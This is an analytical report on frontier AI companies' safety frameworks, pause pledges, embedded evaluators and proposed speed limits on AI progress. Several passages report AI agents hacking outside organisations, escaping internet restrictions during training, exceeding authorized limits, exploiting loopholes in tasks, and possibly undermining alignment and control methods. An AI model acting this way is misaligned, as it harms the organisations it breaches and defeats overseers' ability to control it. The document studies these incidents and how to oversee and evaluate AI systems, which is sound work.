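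Reviewers also found weak authority behind the frameworks. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that its executives want. xAI names no decision-maker, which makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Anthropic did best, partly because it has an officer responsible for its policy and has agreed to outside reviews. Reviewers still criticized Anthropic and its main rivals for making some safeguards depend on what competitors do.

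These grades measure the quality of a document more than what a company does. xAI's framework got a D and Alibaba Cloud's got a D−, even though the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and gave Alibaba credit for having one.

The same evidence also shows whether companies kept a promise to publish a safety framework. Seven of the nine companies in the index made this promise at the Seoul summit in 2024. Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published one, but Mistral and Z.ai (which signed under its former name, Zhipu) had not.

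The companies with the strongest stated commitments to safety aren't necessarily open about everything. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on users. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ranked in the middle. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, perhaps partly because the index added new criteria and more companies, such as xAI, which scored 14.

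### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see things it doesn't publish. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had already tried a similar arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI, then approved what private information it could disclose. METR therefore had much better evidence than an outside reviewer has, but readers can't know what the companies withheld.

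On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organizations would send staff to work as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will make two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, centered on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings.

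Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to check how well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

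An assessor who sees a model at several stages of training can check whether a safety claim in the company's final report is true, which readers can't do from published documents alone. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell whether a result was based on restricted access.

But the access falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he had spoken of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before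 any substantive conversation. That would discourage anyone who wanted to report a skipped test in confidence.

OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking the company's safety claims.

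Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organizations and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to run the program. According to ITPro, political pressure did force it, since OpenAI linked the program to the White House Accord it had signed in September. The disagreement matters for judging sincerity, because a company reveals less about its aims when it does something it would have found hard to refuse. Both could be partly right, because the accord has no legal force but ignoring it would have hurt OpenAI politically. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge, and he fears that the company is retreating from that pledge.

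The program mostly tests whether OpenAI's safety methods work. None of the tasks OpenAI describes covers release schedules or deadlines, so the assessors may learn little about whether competition is making the company hurry. They may also depend on OpenAI's goodwill, and an organization that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index thought payments from developers had already made some outside testing less independent.

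### Whether good scores predict good conduct

OpenAI came first in the audit of the White House commitments. The Future of Life Institute also ranked it first for risk assessment, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five weeks after that date, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic, which the institute ranked first overall, disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organizations.

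This is only weak evidence against the scores, because the number of known incidents also depends on how capable a company's agents are and how hard the company looks for breaches.

The reviewers' written comments were more useful than the C+ for risk assessment because they identified a weakness that soon turned out to matter. They warned that companies were neglecting the risks of using models internally, and that outsiders had finished testing OpenAI's model only after staff had been using it widely within the company.

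Observers can also compare developers by testing their models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarizes a tracker of how AI models behave as agents, which the company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One test measures how often a model exploits a loophole instead of doing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic also score far above xAI in the tracker's index. But on the loophole test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model from the company ranked third in the index, did worse than Grok, at 62.8%.

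Two of Google's larger models did best on another test, which hides malicious instructions in material the AI reads. A company's grade is therefore only a rough guide to how any one of its models will behave. Gray Swan says it funds and controls its public evaluations, but it also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, some of whose models it ranks.

To test whether grades predict conduct, researchers would have to record the grades in advance and compare them with later incidents, adjusting for how capable each company's agents are and how much they run. Nine companies are too few to detect a modest relationship, because the correlation between the rankings by grade and by incidents would have to reach about 0.7 (1 is a perfect match) before chance became an unlikely explanation.

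Lawsuits may provide evidence that companies would not volunteer. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reports. These are allegations, and the state has an interest in making them sound serious. But if the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and test schedules, which could show what OpenAI did and what its leaders thought they were doing.

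## What developers did with their promises to stop or slow down

A company can publish tests and safety policies without falling behind in a race, but it might fall behind if it stops. Promises to stop or slow down are therefore a harder test of its priorities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all made such promises. In summer 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that all four had weakened or dropped them, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic still slowed parts of their work later that year.

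### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The details would be settled case by case, but the Charter said a typical trigger might be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

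Keeping this promise could have made a race much safer. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, having one fewer competitor lowers the risk. A rival helped by OpenAI's staff and computers would also have had a longer lead, which it could have used to work on safety.

But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI. The promise also depended on one project being clearly ahead. When several companies are weeks apart, as in late 2026, each can claim that it will reach AGI first. OpenAI also said in the same Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocating safety from outside wouldn't be enough. Keeping the promise would have meant giving up the lead that this strategy depended on.

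OpenAI never stood aside for a rival. In April 2026 it published new principles that don't mention doing so, according to Euronews (2026). In them, the company says it has become a much larger force in the world. Altman has written that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. This view may explain the omission, since helping one rival build AGI first would concentrate that power in one company.

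In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it lower its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that lowering the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

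The reasoning makes sense for misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from a careless company's model, OpenAI's refusal prevents less harm than before. The reasoning doesn't work for loss of control, because a rival's unguarded system doesn't make OpenAI's own agents any less likely to escape. OpenAI must announce any change, which at least gives outsiders something to check.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

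Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety procedures fall behind.

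People later disagreed about whether such pledges committed a company to pause even if others did not, and the wording was loose enough to allow either reading. In a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's new policy, one participant pointed out that, according to an early explanation of such pledges, they were expected to work mainly by leading to laws, and that the explanation also discussed escape clauses. Another conceded that the explanation contained no explicit promise that one company would pause alone, but thought it would be odd to read it as promising a delay only if others delayed too.

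Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the company argued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

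This is some of the clearest evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the pledge. Companies have a motive to blame their rivals, though, and Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. By 2026 the pledge had also become more likely to constrain the company. Two weeks before dropping it, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models.

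It's also debatable whether a lone pause would make the world less safe. In Gan's illustrative model, a company that holds back alone lowers the risk, mostly because it stops adding to the danger itself. That calculation leaves out any influence a careful company has over its rivals. Anthropic's argument is stronger if that influence is large, but the evidence for such influence is mixed.

In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong case that even thieves backed by a powerful state couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the system hasn't acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic itself promises to keep and analyze records of all critical development work, pursue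 ambitious security projects, and publish reports for outside experts to review. It does not guarantee that these efforts will make the system safe enough.

That threshold may not be far off. Tech Trenches reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times) on well-specified tasks. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. METR's measure is narrower than the policy's, so this doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

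Anthropic still promises to try to meet its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Such a promise can be valuable in an assurance game, but only if each company can check on the others. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification commits Anthropic to nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic.

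### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's original promise was weaker. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company said that if a model approached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment or take other measures. In February 2025 it added that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own use of them might depend on what other companies did. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

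In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk if it couldn't reduce that risk. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers count Meta among the companies "moving the goalposts". Axios does not report an explanation from Meta.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all cite competitors who might not take the same precautions. If each relaxes its rules when another does, one careless newcomer could lead all three to relax theirs. The newcomer could do this with a small market share if its model were dangerous enough for the others to cite.

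### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The pause may therefore have delayed later models more than it delayed Astra.

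OpenAI slowed down again in September, after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions. The company stopped that run and then paused other training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the company itself decided when the pause would end.

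OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure, so outsiders can only guess at it from the company's releases. Reuters reported that month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits. In October, Google took first place on Artificial Analysis' index, and Anthropic followed in early November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the report.

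Losing the lead for those weeks was probably a serious loss for OpenAI, but it's hard to say how much of it the company accepted for safety's sake. An agent that exceeds its permissions is also a bad product, and a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have shelved it too. Pausing the training of models that were far from release is better evidence of caution, because customers would never have seen the problem.

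Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't come out in October but couldn't observe the training pauses. The assessors who joined OpenAI in November came too late to check the pauses, and their assignments concern alignment and monitoring more than schedules.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's slowdown in August also followed security failures. After its models breached three organizations during tests, it stopped cybersecurity tests by outside groups and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, which are simulated settings where models practice tasks. It announced these measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

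Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's next delay. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

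Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to areas such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If they stay in those areas after January, the transfers could matter more than the six-week pause.

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress at the usual rate is about 1.6 points, roughly a third of the margin by which Claude Fable 5.2 set its record in November. The actual loss is probably smaller, since Amodei acknowledges that smaller experiments are continuing and will make up for part of the delay. Lifland's group estimates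 that delaying one large training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. According to Freedom Bunker, releases will resume once Anthropic is better at detecting misuse. The pause could cost Anthropic a lot of revenue if it lasts, but the company was already selling the top-ranked model, Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

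Nobody outside Anthropic saw its original schedule, so the delay is hard to verify. Tech Trenches found some support for it in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October for its share sale. The company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft, and warned that safety measures could slow the company down relative to competitors. False statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the prospectus is better evidence than an essay. It doesn't confirm the exact dates, or that the work will begin only when the safeguards are ready. Embedded evaluators could confirm both if Anthropic let them see its plans and publish their findings.

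Anthropic has also begun experimenting with a waiting period for its newest models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research are exempt. Amodei says the wait may get longer.

The exemption makes the rule hard to enforce. A researcher might use the new model to design a better way of training AI to follow instructions, which could make the next model both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei doesn't say who will check how staff use the model during the two weeks, or whether Anthropic will publish a record. The wait disrupts Anthropic's work very little, since researchers can keep using the previous model.

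### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants Congress to make all frontier developers take similar precautions. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he lists five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

UA.News describes the first three proposed requirements. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before each round of training, before using it internally, and before selling it, and report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed independent organizations would test models for dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. A regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. Every frontier developer would also have to let evaluators work inside the company.

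The speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei says today's AI can't do this without people but may soon be able to. After training a frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop more capable ones, which would give people time to study it first. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

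In thezvi, Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but asks who would decide whether a risk assessment was good enough. He thinks a reluctant company could produce a report that met the law's wording but revealed little. He notes that Anthropic itself has written a framework to comply with California's AI law, SB 53, separate from its own safety policy. He adds that the major companies already test their models, so a testing requirement matters only if someone can act on a bad result. A regulator's power to ban a release would help if the regulator was willing to use it against a company with a popular product.

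### OpenAI's evolving limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.

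News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. He wanted developers to agree on common measures of progress and on how much their monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold.

As the main measure of intelligence, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

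perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If a model gives every correct word a 25% chance, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. At 50%, its perplexity is 2, so a lower number means better prediction.

Perplexity is precise, but it may miss some of what makes an AI agent dangerous. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to hack a company. A model's perplexity also depends on the text testers choose. OpenAI would use other tests too, and a lot would depend on them.

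OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how reliably people can tell what a model is doing. It hasn't proposed a number, a date or a body to enforce the limits. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

OpenAI has already decided to publish how its models' perplexity improves over time, despite the commercial sensitivity. This could help give rivals the shared measure they need before they can agree on a limit. But Emery-Xu and colleagues' work on races suggests that when competitors are nearly level and a small lead is likely to decide the winner, learning how close they are can make them speed up.

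Altman and Brockman also write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they ask every frontier developer to make the same commitment. The 2018 Charter expressed a similar sentiment and described a typical trigger, but the new statement does not yet make clear when OpenAI would have to stop.

### What anyone has to do about speed

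The White House Accord is the only one of the three that companies have signed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The agreement is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would require about speed |
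|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | Signed, but voluntary | Nothing |
| **Amodei's principles** | A proposal to Congress | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps develop better ones |
| **OpenAI's evolving limits** | A proposal to other developers | A stop at each capability threshold until safeguards are adequate |
| **Anthropic's 14-day rule** | In use at Anthropic, which can change it | A wait of 14 days, with safety work exempt |

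Anthropic is therefore the only company with a rule in force about speed, and it could repeal that rule at any time. The Accord might still help indirectly if the auditors could verify a slowdown. Gan expects the Accord to leave the pressure to race unchanged.

OpenAI's limits would be stricter than Amodei's waiting period if developers set the thresholds low, because a company without good enough safeguards would have to stop until it developed them. A waiting period ends on a fixed date unless an agency extends it, so it is easier to enforce but less closely tied to the danger.

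### How much time a waiting period would buy

Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reached its most dangerous capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested his waiting period with the AI Futures Project's latest model of rapid AI progress. In their projections, which depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, a 60-day wait after each new AI model would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37.

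Waiting to use a new model slows research only a little, because the company continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. As an invented example, suppose the old model makes research twice as fast and the new one would make it 2.4 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of ordinary research instead of 144. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 24 days' worth in 10 days. These delays add up to months only if the company has to wait for many models.

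If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would need a wait of almost six months per model. The actual figure might be higher, since the 60-day wait adds less delay per day than the 14-day wait. Companies could also train their models in smaller steps, or argue that an upgrade was too minor to count as a new frontier model.

A short wait might still prevent some accidents. If a new model had learned to hide its intentions, researchers would have two months to discover this before it wrote code for its successor. Gould and Bostock's total doesn't measure that benefit, which depends on how good the tests are.

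A four-month delay could also use up much of the American lead, which Amodei puts at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. He wants to protect that lead by limiting exports of advanced chips while seeking coordination with China on safety.

### Who would gain from the rules

The charge that leading developers want regulation to keep out newcomers also applies to the waiting period. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just sold $81 billion of shares can easily pay for evaluators and a 90-day wait, while a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with much less money.

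The costs of testing and evaluation fit this argument better than the wait does. Anthropic applies its own 14-day rule only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress used the same definition, companies still catching up wouldn't have to wait, and the leader would lose some of its advantage. A leader that only wanted to protect its position would have little reason to propose such a rule. But if the law covered every company near the frontier, they would all have to wait, and the leader's position would be safer.

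Tech Trenches gives more direct evidence that Anthropic asked for weaker rules in private than in public. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the report, one of Anthropic's policy leads said the company would change the wording about state rules.

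In his November essay, by contrast, Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. The draft may show what Anthropic wanted, or only what it thought Congress might pass. The draft's test for halting a model would suit an imminent cyberattack but would be much harder to satisfy for a model that might corrupt its successor a year later. The essay has made it harder for Anthropic to support a weak bill, because critics can now quote Amodei against his own company.

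Startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, who accuses established companies of shutting out newcomers, also distrusts the officials who would enforce the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the regulators who could switch it off. A regulator with that power could favor one company over another, and the AI Futures Project has raised a similar worry about official estimates of risk. But without a regulator, each company would decide for itself when its models were safe enough.

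### Shareholders and politicians

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, more than any company before it, according to UA.News. Its leaders now have to explain any delay to shareholders who invested in a fast-growing business. Martin wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in September that the market gave even leaders who sincerely wanted to slow down a strong incentive not to. AI stocks had just fallen after Amodei and other executives called for restraint.

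Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, the day of the essay, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before. Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking an MSCI index had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell from the rise how investors judged the delay. Investors may also have already known about the delay from the prospectus. A September-style slowdown across the whole industry would threaten far more revenue than a six-week delay at one company.

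OpenAI faces the same pressure before its own listing. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay the listing. The delay would let the company go a little longer without public shareholders, but it would also postpone a large source of money.

Google hasn't announced a comparable pause. Logan Kilpatrick, one of its AI leaders, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Google then released four models that autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI can cite this as a reason for common rules, though their shareholders can also use it to argue that the companies should stop slowing down.

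Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply, but President Trump is a serious obstacle to one. On the day he signed the Accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. He also has an economic reason to resist a slowdown. Spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of the American economy in 2027, according to a projection cited by Martin. Congress would need his signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses, to enact a law limiting the pace of AI development.

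Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. So far, however, states have done most of the regulating. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so a state law could regulate the three leading companies without the president's approval. A federal law that stopped states from going further would prevent that.
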